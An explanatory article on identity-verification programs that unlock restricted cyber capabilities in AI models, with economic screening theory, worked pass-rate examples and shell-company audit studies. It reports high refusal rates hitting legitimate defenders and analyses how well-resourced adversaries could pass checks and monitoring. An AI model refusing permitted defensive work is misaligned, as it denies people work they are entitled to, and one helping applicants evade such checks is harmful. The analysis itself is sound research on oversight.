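# Adverse selection in identity verification for dangerous AI capabilities

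## Access programs that verify who is asking

Identity verification is a way to decide who may use AI capabilities that could do serious harm. Most of these capabilities are dual-use. For example, the ability to find flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. AI companies block much of this for the general public. Since early 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have each set up an access program that gives verified users computer security capabilities that the company blocks for everyone else.

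Such a program screens applicants, admitting some and refusing others. Screening can lead to what economists call adverse selection, in which the terms of admission raise the share of unwanted applicants among those admitted. For example, an intelligence service can pay for a registered company with an office, a website and certified staff, while a self-taught researcher who reports software flaws in her spare time may have nothing to show except the reports.

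### One request, two purposes

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to explain why a prompt's wording often doesn't reveal its purpose. The person typing it may want to repair the code or find a way into a system. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner never intended, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. Both attackers and defenders need exploits, which defenders write to test whether a flaw is dangerous and whether a repair has worked.

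Developers can try to sort requests by their text alone. They train the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that scan traffic for signs of misuse. When a request's purpose is ambiguous, developers must risk either blocking legitimate work or allowing misuse. Anthropic chose caution for its general models. Its safeguards block most cyber work, and the company is still trying to reduce false alarms in ordinary secure coding, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

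Verifying a user's identity gives the developer something besides the prompt to consider when deciding whether to answer. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated this with a publicly known flaw in a web framework, using the same prompts at different levels of access. The first prompt asked for a working demonstration of the attack. The standard GPT-5.5 refused, or offered a harmless substitute such as a version scanner, but in a verified defender's account the same model wrote the demonstration. A follow-up prompt asked for the attack to run against a live internet address. The model refused this request even from the verified defender, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group that had passed stronger checks, went ahead.

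### From bank customers to AI users

The method comes from finance. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the seller reviews a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before a sale. Governments first required these checks of banks, to stop criminals from moving money under other names. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and the Patriot Act of 2001 required them to verify the identity of anyone opening an account.

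Companies are harder to check than people. A shell company is registered but has no real business, while a front company appears to do ordinary business but acts for a hidden party. In either case, the documents the company gives a bank may not name its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. A 2016 US Treasury rule therefore required banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company opening an account, along with one person who controls it.

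In October 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying the practice to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, which many developers rent. American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips abroad but largely not their rental over the internet. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to identify customers who bought computing power above a set threshold and report the risky ones to the government. In an executive order on AI that same month, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to draft a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models.

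That proposal concerned people who build models. Checks on people who use them came later and were mild at first. In April 2025 OpenAI announced identity checks for organizations seeking API access to some of its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that one identity document could verify only one organization every 90 days. The announcement followed OpenAI's statement that it would remove accounts from China and North Korea that it suspected of surveillance and influence operations. Unlike a cloud company, a model developer can read what customers ask for and compare their stated purpose with their actual use.

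### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI expected other developers to release similarly capable models soon, including some that anyone could download, and wanted defenders to be able to use its own models first.

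On April 14, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also announced more tiers, the highest of which offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model less likely to refuse security work. OpenAI wanted to use "clear, objective criteria", including strong KYC checks, and to automate them over time. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organizations to sign up. Most were large banks and technology or security companies, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and Nvidia. Some specialist research firms, such as Trail of Bits, received usage credits.

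In August OpenAI reorganized the program, by then called Daybreak, into the two tiers that still exist. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as reviewing code and analyzing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, for work that includes penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system, with permission, to find its weak points.

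The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about the refusals. The test covered only the hardest kind of request, so it understates what Blue members gain in everyday defense. For the most dangerous material, though, access depended almost entirely on whether someone was admitted to Red.

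OpenAI has since narrowed access. The August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals and organizations, but by late November, according to OpenAI's help pages, individuals could apply only for Blue, apart from a few who hold Red access as an exception. Looser safeguards on the strongest general models now also require Red. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI (2026) rates as Critical, which means among other things that it can find previously unknown security flaws with the right tools. Blue members use Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with the same safeguards as the public. An independent researcher who has passed every check open to individuals therefore gets no looser safeguards on OpenAI's best models, although OpenAI says it is working on extending them to Blue members for Astra. Even Red members need further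 approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

Individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for a plan, protect the account with a physical security key and verify their identity. Organizations fill in a form and then complete Know Your Business verification with Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI then runs its own checks of eligibility and suitability, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Its stated factors include the intended use, risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. Assessing that ability takes more judgment than a fairly objective identity check, and relying on such judgment fits poorly with the aim OpenAI announced in April.

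### Anthropic: from chosen partners to applicants

Anthropic instead limited access to selected organizations. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this restricted access with OpenAI's attempt, a week later, to reach defenders broadly.

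In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, choosing them for what they protect. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on the software of most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. An invented company is unlikely to meet this standard because the selection begins with software that the world already relies on. Nearly every genuine defender fails it too, as Anthropic acknowledged when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

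A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, took applications from security teams and relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In August the company also tried widening access in a way that relies less on identity checks, by letting business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 and receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a repair or an alert.

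On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older verification scheme into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. Glasswing members move into the top tier, where Anthropic and the US government vet each organization together, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). On October 8 Anthropic added a separate program for operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. It described this program as combining its models with on-site engineers and threat research (Anthropic, 2026).

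The table gives the rules for the three tiers as of early December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team tests its own organization's or a client's systems by attacking them with permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work covered** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
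| **Who may apply** | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| **Evidence asked** | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; for organizations also legal name, address and registration number; a description of the security work | As for organizations under Defense, plus proof of the testing team's or firm's standing | As for organizations under Defense, plus proof of authority to test such systems and an account of the work that Red Team Access does not allow |
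| **Security measures the organization must attest to** | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced weekly (stricter from December 15) | Login that resists phishing, company-controlled devices, background checks and others | Those for Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| **User limit** | None by default; an individual's approval covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| **Data retention** | Required, with an exemption for some organizations | Same | Same |
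| **Target review time** | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer because of demand | None set |

Most of the documentation requirements apply to the middle tier. An established testing firm needs only one of the following in its own name: a recognized testing accreditation, full membership in the international forum of incident response teams, authority to assign entries in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known software flaws), or a recent credit in that list for finding a flaw. A company's in-house red team needs more. It must show proof of a security program, such as a current certificate or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It must also provide the name of the team's leader, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and some evidence of the testers' skill.

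Smaller testing firms that have none of the proofs accepted from established firms can instead show a business registration at least one year old, public information about their services, two or more testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic requires all four and still does not promise approval. In place of recognition by an outside body, it accepts the firm's age, qualified staff and record of paid work. This helps a young firm with a few clients but not a lone tester, however skilled, because individuals cannot rise above Defense Access.

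A rejected applicant may try again after seven days, and one who qualifies only for a lower tier receives it in the meantime. Honest applicants can still be refused because of their circumstances. An October version of the rules for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed several such reasons, including the risk of diversion, in which an approved buyer passes a controlled good or service to a barred one, and the risk that somebody could compel the organization to give access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

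Approval does not allow a member to pass the capabilities on to others. This matters because resellers sell access to AI models through accounts they control, which hides the real user. OpenAI forbids resale and limits Daybreak to a member's internal work. It directs companies that want to build Daybreak into products to a separate partner program. Anthropic requires its own approval for each service a member offers to clients. It most readily accepts services in which the member's staff operate the model and the client receives finished work without writing prompts.

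Both companies also monitor members after admitting them. Anthropic retains members' data by default to look for misuse, and its rules call for human review of automated warnings. Organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for its strongest models may keep that exemption for internal use. Anthropic has less data to review for those members, so it relies more on having admitted the right organizations.

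### Biology and Google

Anthropic's three tiers change only the safeguards on computer security. The safeguards on research biology stay in force for every member, even those it has vetted with the government. OpenAI moved toward vetted access in biology before it did so for hacking. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, described a special access program for life science research, with less restricted models for vetted customers in fields such as biodefense. The review was to cover an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as its intended use. A laboratory has physical premises and materials to protect, so a reviewer has more to examine than at a software firm.

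Google took a smaller step in April 2025, when it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organizations, professionals and non-profits for research. Google also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, where customers can apply for any of Anthropic's three tiers. Anthropic decides on each application.

### Who gets in, and who stays out

Applicants to these programs differ in their intentions and in their ability to pass checks. A well-resourced adversary is a state, state-backed group, large criminal group or barred company that can pay for a convincing identity. An opportunistic adversary wants to misuse the capability but has little money, skill or patience for passing checks. A constrained legitimate user is honest but lacks the documents, money, affiliation or nationality that a check requires. A check's pass rate for a group is the share of applicants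 from that group it admits. A high pass rate for honest users overall can hide a low one for constrained users.

Whether the programs suffer from adverse selection depends on which adversaries get in and which honest users stay out, and a program may do well on one and poorly on the other. A demand for a photo ID and a selfie may turn away most opportunists but let through a front company with real employees, so a program that stops a thousand opportunists could still admit the few adversaries who would do the most damage. Keeping honest users out harms them and the people they protect, and the harm includes lost business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that advantage in the security industry, which used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models. A small testing firm that waits months for approval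 competes in the meantime against firms that already have access.

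## The theory of when screening selects the wrong applicants

Applicants to an access program know what they want the model for, but the company reviewing their applications doesn't. Used-car buyers, employers and insurers face much the same problem, and economists worked out its consequences in the 1970s. Their papers lead to a fairly precise condition for when a screening requirement keeps out the people it is meant to keep out.

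### Hidden quality and costly signals

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) begins with used cars, whose sellers know their quality but whose buyers don't. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars keep them, the average falls, and buyers offer less. In Akerlof's numerical example, the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a buyer values each car at 1.5 times as much as its owner does. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth at most p/2 to its owner and at most 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

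Akerlof saw the same pattern in health insurance, where textbooks already called it adverse selection. When an insurer raises its premium to cover the sick, the healthiest customers leave first, and the average cost of those who remain rises. The burden of applying to an access program can work like the premium. Extra forms may deter a defender with a modest need for the model well before they deter an intelligence service. Akerlof also counted the honest trade that cheaters drive away as part of the cost of dishonesty, as well as what they take from their victims.

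Guarantees, brand names and licenses can restore some trust. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such assurances carry information. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be but can see other attributes. Spence distinguished indices, which are fixed attributes such as nationality, from signals, which are attributes such as education that an applicant can acquire by spending time, money or effort.

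In Spence's main example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers 0.5. Education doesn't make anyone better at the job. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets y units ends up with 2 − y. If y is above 1, that is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y/2, which is more than 1 if y is below 2. So only the more productive workers will meet a requirement between 1 and 2 units.

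The sorting depends on the difference in cost. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence showed that such a requirement can nonetheless persist, even though every applicant bears the cost of meeting it. A requirement that does sort applicants can still be higher than necessary. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 units sorts no better and increases the cost to productive workers. There may also be no available requirement that separates the groups. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one would be too easy and three would be too expensive for anyone. Access programs face a similar gap between requiring a photo ID, which most people have, and requiring a company with certified staff and a record of client work.

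Whether something can serve as a signal also depends on how much the applicant stands to gain. Spence gave the example of owning a house when applying for a loan. People could buy a house to look creditworthy, but they don't because it would cost far more than they would gain, so a lender can treat ownership almost as a fixed fact. Similarly, acquiring an established company to pass screening would cost an opportunist far more than access is worth, but a state that badly wants access would accept the expense.

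### The separation condition

Spence's workers all gain the same amount from passing but differ in how burdensome they find it. A hurdle can also sort people who find it equally burdensome but gain different amounts from passing. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) asked how a government can direct benefits to people whose need it can't observe. One of their answers was the ordeal, a pure burden that claimants must accept to qualify. If one claimant would get 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10, and the ordeal takes 11 units from each, only the needier claimant will still apply. Eyal and Herlitz, introducing a later symposium on ordeals, give waiting times, travel and form-filling in health care as examples.

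Both kinds of sorting follow from one condition. Suppose a hurdle has height h. Each unit of height costs an honest applicant c and an adversary C, and passing is worth g to the honest applicant and G to the adversary. The honest applicant goes ahead if h is at most g/c, and the adversary gives up if h is above G/C. A height that does both exists only if

C/G > c/g

The cost of passing, relative to the gain, must be higher for the adversary than for the honest applicant. Spence's range of 1 to 2 is the special case where both gains are 1 and the costs are 1 and 0.5.

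If the applicant who gains 100 is the adversary and the one who gains 10 is honest, the same ordeal admits only the adversary. For this reason, Nichols and Zeckhauser required that restrictions burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients.

Screening can still select the wrong applicants when its requirements cost an adversary more than a legitimate user. In an invented example, meeting a program's requirements costs a state-backed group $200,000, because it has to create a convincing business, and costs an independent researcher $5,000. Access is worth $10 million to the group and $20,000 to the researcher. The group pays forty times as much, but this is only 2% of its gain, while the researcher gives up 25%. Raising both costs proportionally would drive out the researcher long before the group. The same requirements would deter an opportunist who had to pay $200,000 for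 access worth $2,000.

Limited budgets make this worse, because the condition assumes that anyone who gains more than the cost can pay it. If the researcher has only $1,000 to spend, the $5,000 requirement excludes her even though access is worth four times the cost. The calculation should therefore use the smaller of the applicant's gain and its budget. Both may be large for a state, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have almost no budget even if the value of access is high.

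A company that can't raise an adversary's costs enough can try to reduce what the adversary gains. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies insurers that can't tell which customers are likely to have accidents. An insurer in the model can offer full coverage at a high price and partial coverage at a low price. High-risk customers choose full coverage because a gap in coverage would cost them more, while low-risk customers accept the gap to get the lower price. The customers sort themselves, but the low-risk ones lose the benefit of full coverage.

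Nichols and Zeckhauser applied similar reasoning to welfare. If claimants receive basic housing in place of some cash, a poor family that would have rented such housing anyway loses little, but the benefit becomes less attractive to an impostor with a hidden income. Anthropic's offer to scan customers' own code and return only the flaws it finds and fixes for them fits this model better than any identity check. A defender loses some control over the work, while an attacker loses most of what it wanted, provided it can't submit somebody else's code as its own.

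Such a restriction is weaker when customers can get the rest elsewhere. Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that each customer buys one policy, or that insurers know about each other's sales. In a later model by Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, customers and insurers choose what to disclose, and high-risk customers top up their coverage with an undisclosed second policy. Users who get limited access from one AI developer might similarly turn to another for the capabilities they still lack.

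### When some applicants are better at passing

So far each applicant has either paid to pass or stayed away. In real checks, applicants can improve the evidence being scored, some more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models a screener that announces a passing score, after which applicants decide whether to raise their own scores. The screener knows how hard this is for each group but must use one passing score for everybody.

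As a simplified case, suppose applicants deserve admission if their true score is at least 0.5. To pass, wealthy applicants will raise their score by up to 0.3, and poor applicants by up to 0.1. A passing score of 0.8 would sort the wealthy applicants perfectly, and 0.6 would do the same for the poor ones. If the screener compromises on 0.7, it admits a wealthy applicant with a true score of 0.4 and refuses a poor one with a true score of 0.55. Hu and colleagues proved that every sensible passing score leads to errors, and that the screener wrongly admits only applicants from the group that can raise its scores more easily and wrongly refuses only applicants from the other group. These errors occur even under the best available rule, so they aren't evidence that the screener was careless.

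In the model, separate passing scores would solve the problem because group membership is fixed. Anthropic's alternative requirements for small testing firms are a partial version of this. But an adversary may be able to choose which kind of applicant to resemble, in which case the more lenient route would attract it too. Subsidizing the poorer group's costs is another option, but Hu and colleagues found cases in which this benefits only the screener and leaves both groups worse off, because the screener's best passing score changes in response.

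The evidence also becomes less informative as access becomes more valuable. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) distinguishes what people would do if nobody were judging them from their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that behavior. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the trait the observer cares about. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) attributes noise in such evidence to differences in gaming ability, which suggests that a screener could discount exaggeration if everyone exaggerated equally. If this carries over to access programs, a certificate or company record that was good evidence of honest purpose for a mediocre model may be poor evidence for a much stronger one.

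Expert reviewers can reduce the reliance on costly proof. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) models employers who have some direct but imperfect information about workers, with some employers better informed than others. In the model, some good workers skip the costly education and still find jobs with the better-informed employers. Similarly, a security reviewer could judge a self-taught researcher by reading their past flaw reports, without asking for a certificate. This is more useful for assessing skill than intent, since a capable attacker may also have good reports to show.

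### The pass-rate rule

These models explain why groups pass at different rates. To find out who ends up inside the program, one needs only the groups' sizes and pass rates. If a group makes up a share s of applicants and has a pass rate p, a fraction s × p of all applicants are members of that group who pass. The fraction of all applicants who pass is the average pass rate, which weights each group by its size. Dividing one by the other gives

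share after screening = share before × (group's pass rate ÷ average pass rate)

A group's share therefore rises exactly when its pass rate is above the average. A check can stop many members of a group and still increase the group's share if it stops a larger proportion of everyone else.

Consider an invented program with 10,100 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Pass rate | Admitted on average |
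|---|---|---|---|
| Documented legitimate users | 6,000 | 95% | 5,700 |
| Constrained legitimate users | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Well-resourced adversaries | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The program admits 7,312.5 applicants on average, or 72.4% of those who apply. Adversaries as a whole pass only 12.5% of the time, so their share falls from 0.99% of applicants to 0.17% of members. Well-resourced adversaries pass 80% of the time, which is above average, so their share rises from 0.099% to 0.109%. Someone who looked only at the share of all adversaries would miss this rise and conclude that the check works well. The program also refuses 2,700 of the 10,000 honest applicants, or 27%.

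How much the check reduces harm depends on how dangerous each kind of adversary is. If all adversaries are equally dangerous, total harm falls by 87.5% compared with admitting everyone. If a well-resourced adversary instead does 100 times the harm of an opportunist, total harm falls by 26%, from 1,090 units to 804.5, where one unit is the harm done by one opportunist. Harm per member rises by about 2%, because membership shrinks slightly more than harm does. Total harm falls by at least 20% in this example however dangerous the well-resourced adversaries are, because the check stops a fifth of them.

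These comparisons are with a program that admits everyone. Compared with blocking the capability for everyone, the program adds 804.5 units of harm and gives 7,300 honest users access. It is worth running if the average honest user does enough good to offset about a ninth of the harm that one opportunist does. That condition may be easy to meet for software used by millions, but much harder for a capability that could help someone start an epidemic.

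The verdict is sensitive to the pass rates. In the table below, each row changes only the rates listed, and a well-resourced adversary still does 100 times the harm of an opportunist.

| Check | Adversaries' share of members | Well-resourced share of members | Honest applicants refused | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 0.990% | 0.099% | 0% | 0% |
| Original pass rates | 0.171% | 0.109% | 27% | 26% |
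| Constrained users pass at 60% | 0.154% | 0.099% | 19% | 26% |
| Well-resourced adversaries pass at 50% | 0.130% | 0.068% | 27% | 54% |
| Well-resourced adversaries pass at 95% | 0.191% | 0.130% | 27% | 12% |
| Stricter paperwork: 90%, 20%, 1% and 75%, in the order of the groups above | 0.135% | 0.121% | 38% | 31% |

Screening raises well-resourced adversaries' share of admitted users only if their pass rate is above the average, about 72%. If constrained users pass more often, at a rate of about 59%, that share drops back to its starting level, even though the program admits just as many adversaries and harm doesn't change. The share is therefore a poor measure of success on its own.

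Stricter paperwork has the opposite effect. It reduces harm by another five percentage points, but the program refuses 1,100 more honest applicants and the well-resourced share rises. Real pass rates may be quite different. Researchers have measured some by sending disguised applicants to banks and to sellers of dangerous materials.

### Three claims about adversaries

People who say that a check "lets the bad guys in" may mean that some adversaries pass, that adversaries become a larger share of those admitted, or that the adversaries who pass are the most capable. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

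Some adversaries will pass almost any check. A single confirmed case proves this, but it doesn't show that the program does more harm than good. The closest formal study, *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011), models an airport security program that gives travelers lighter screening after a background check, on the assumption that terrorists would apply too. The effort saved on trusted travelers goes into searching everybody else more thoroughly.

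In one of their cases, ordinary screening catches 80 of 100 attackers and misses 20. The program's background check rejects 70% of the attackers who apply and 20% of the innocent applicants. If half the public and a quarter of the attackers apply, and the program reduces screening by the best amount, the number of attackers who get through falls to 13.3. If every attacker applies, the number is 19.6, barely below the 20 missed by ordinary screening. If only a tenth of the public applies, the program has no benefit once a quarter of the attackers apply. A better background check, which rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of innocent applicants, lowers the number to 13.3 even if half the public and every attacker apply.

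So a program can admit attackers and still improve security, but according to RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), the effort it saves must go into screening the remaining travelers. A later analysis of PreCheck, the actual US program, found a small effect under most assumptions, with estimates ranging from a gain in risk reduction of perhaps 1% to a loss of about 0.1%, as reported in Schneier on Security's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (2016). An AI access program doesn't automatically save effort that can be used elsewhere. To improve security, it has to let the company be stricter with the general public, or help defenders enough to make up for the adversaries it admits.

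Only the claim that screening makes adversaries a larger share matches the definition of adverse selection. It holds only if adversaries pass more often than honest applicants, so counting adversaries alone can't establish it. In the worked example it is false for adversaries as a whole, but it would be true if at least 91 of the 100 adversaries were well-resourced and the pass rates stayed the same. Something close to this could happen if opportunists learned that they would probably fail and stopped applying. Adversaries would then make up a smaller share of applicants, but screening would increase that share.

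For screening to favor the most capable adversaries, they only need to pass more often than other adversaries do. In the worked example, well-resourced adversaries make up 10% of adversary applicants and 64% of the adversaries admitted. Even if their pass rate fell to 50%, they would still make up more than half of those admitted. This problem seems the most likely of the three to affect a program that otherwise works, because the evidence the program asks for usually costs money. It also matters for monitoring, because adversaries who can afford a convincing identity may be better at hiding what they do with the model.

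### Why most alarms are false

Adversaries are rare among applicants, so even an accurate check refuses mostly honest people. In the worked example, the check refuses an average of 2,787.5 applicants, of whom 2,700 are honest users, 85.5 are opportunists and 2 are well-resourced adversaries. About 97% of the people refused are therefore honest, and fewer than one in a thousand is a well-resourced adversary.

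The imbalance is far greater at airports. Jackson and colleagues assumed 100 terrorist trips among 625 million trips a year. If the better of the two background checks were applied separately to every trip, it would flag 90 terrorist trips and about 62.5 million innocent ones, or one true alarm in roughly 700,000. Screeners can therefore learn almost nothing from a trusted-program refusal about whether a particular traveler is dangerous. The check is still useful because refused travelers only go through ordinary screening.

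The same arithmetic applies to monitoring members after admission. Suppose the invented program reviews its 7,312.5 members with a test that catches 99% of adversaries and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It flags about 12 adversaries and 73 honest users, so roughly six alarms in seven are false. For most alarms to be true, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.17% of honest members. This is a reason to have a person review an alarm before acting on it, and to make the first response mild. Alarms are still worth investigating, because a flagged member is about 85 times as likely to be an adversary as an average member.

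Wrongful refusals are also hard to learn from. Spence's employers correct their beliefs by watching how the people they hire perform. If those beliefs lead them to hire no one from a group, they see nothing that would change their minds. Likewise, a company that refuses every applicant without a business registration never sees what those applicants would have done with the model. It can easily mistake the lack of evidence against its rule for a sign that the rule works.

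### Repeat applications, penalties and revocation

The pass rates above assume one attempt each. If every rejected applicant can try twice more, with the same independent chance of passing each time, the pass rate rises from 5% to 14% for opportunists, from 40% to 78% for constrained users and from 80% to 99% for well-resourced adversaries. The program then reduces total harm by 8% instead of 26%, but it also refuses about 9% of honest users instead of 27%.

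Attempts are rarely independent in this way. A constrained user who lacks an accepted document will fail for the same reason each time, while an adversary with money can come back with better evidence. If constrained users gain nothing from the extra attempts and everyone else gains as above, well-resourced adversaries make up 0.13% of members. Anthropic's seven-day wait before a new application delays repeat attempts but doesn't change who benefits from them. Telling honest users which document would be acceptable helps them more, although adversaries can use that information too.

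In the trusted traveler model, an attacker who fails the background check faces no penalty and joins the ordinary line, so apart from the effort, even an applicant with a small chance of passing may as well apply. If failure does carry a penalty, and we ignore the effort of applying, an applicant with pass rate p stops applying once the penalty exceeds p/(1 − p) times the gain from passing. With the original pass rates, a penalty of about one nineteenth of the gain deters an opportunist, while a constrained user gives up at two thirds of the gain and a well-resourced adversary at four times the gain. Since the adversary's gain may also be much larger, a penalty for merely failing the check would drive away nearly all constrained users before it deterred any well-resourced adversaries. A penalty for proven deception spares honest applicants, but someone has to prove the deception and be able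 to punish whoever is behind it.

Revocation, which means withdrawing access after admission, can prevent only the harm that an adversary has not yet done. Rothschild and Stiglitz saw little value in information that arrives after the sale, which an insurer can use only to "lock the barn after the horse has been stolen". An AI company can make better use of such information because it can monitor how members use the model and stop serving them at any time. If the eight well-resourced adversaries in the example spread their harm evenly over a year and the company caught each of them after three months, the total would fall from 800 units to 200. But if each obtained a finished exploit in its first week, revocation after three months would prevent almost none of the harm.

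A user can also keep access after the facts that justified it have changed. Jackson and colleagues noted that more frequent reviews could catch some travelers who pass the check honestly and later become terrorists. Reviewing travelers twice a year instead of once could double the program's cost per person. If an AI company passed that cost on to its members, a large firm would hardly notice, but some constrained users would drop out.

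## Experiments in buying anonymous companies and bank accounts

Since about 2010, three political scientists have measured how often applicants pass customer checks in practice by applying under different identities to firms that set up companies and banks that hold company accounts. International rules require both to identify their customers and to check risky ones more closely.

Anyone can buy a shell company online for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, usually from a firm that files the paperwork. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to identify a company's beneficial owner. When the research began, hardly any government register held that information, so it usually went unrecorded unless the firm selling the company collected it.

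### Twenty-one invented consultants

In the first study, *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants, who all gave much the same reasons for wanting a company: to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

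The placebo profile was a harmless customer from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption profile was a consultant on government purchasing from a country with a reputation for bribery, such as Uzbekistan. The terrorism profile was a Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni citizen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other emails added a sentence to the basic message that mentioned the FATF's identification rule, mentioned both the rule and the penalties for breaking it, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

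The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, so that the groups receiving different emails would be similar on average. They ran a separate experiment on 1,722 American firms. When a firm didn't answer within about a week, they sent a reminder, and when a reply left out the documents, they asked again. They recorded no reply as one outcome, and two people independently sorted each reply into one of four others: a refusal, a request for a certified copy of a government photo ID (full compliance with the rules), a request for some weaker proof of identity, or an offer that required no proof at all.

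The table gives the results, excluding the separate American experiment. The last column shows offers without ID as a share of replies, so it leaves out firms that never answered.

| Email | Number sent | No reply | Refused | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID | No ID, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| Corruption profile | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 19.1% |
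| Terrorism profile | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 12.9% |
| Rule mentioned | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% | 17.4% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% | 15.0% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

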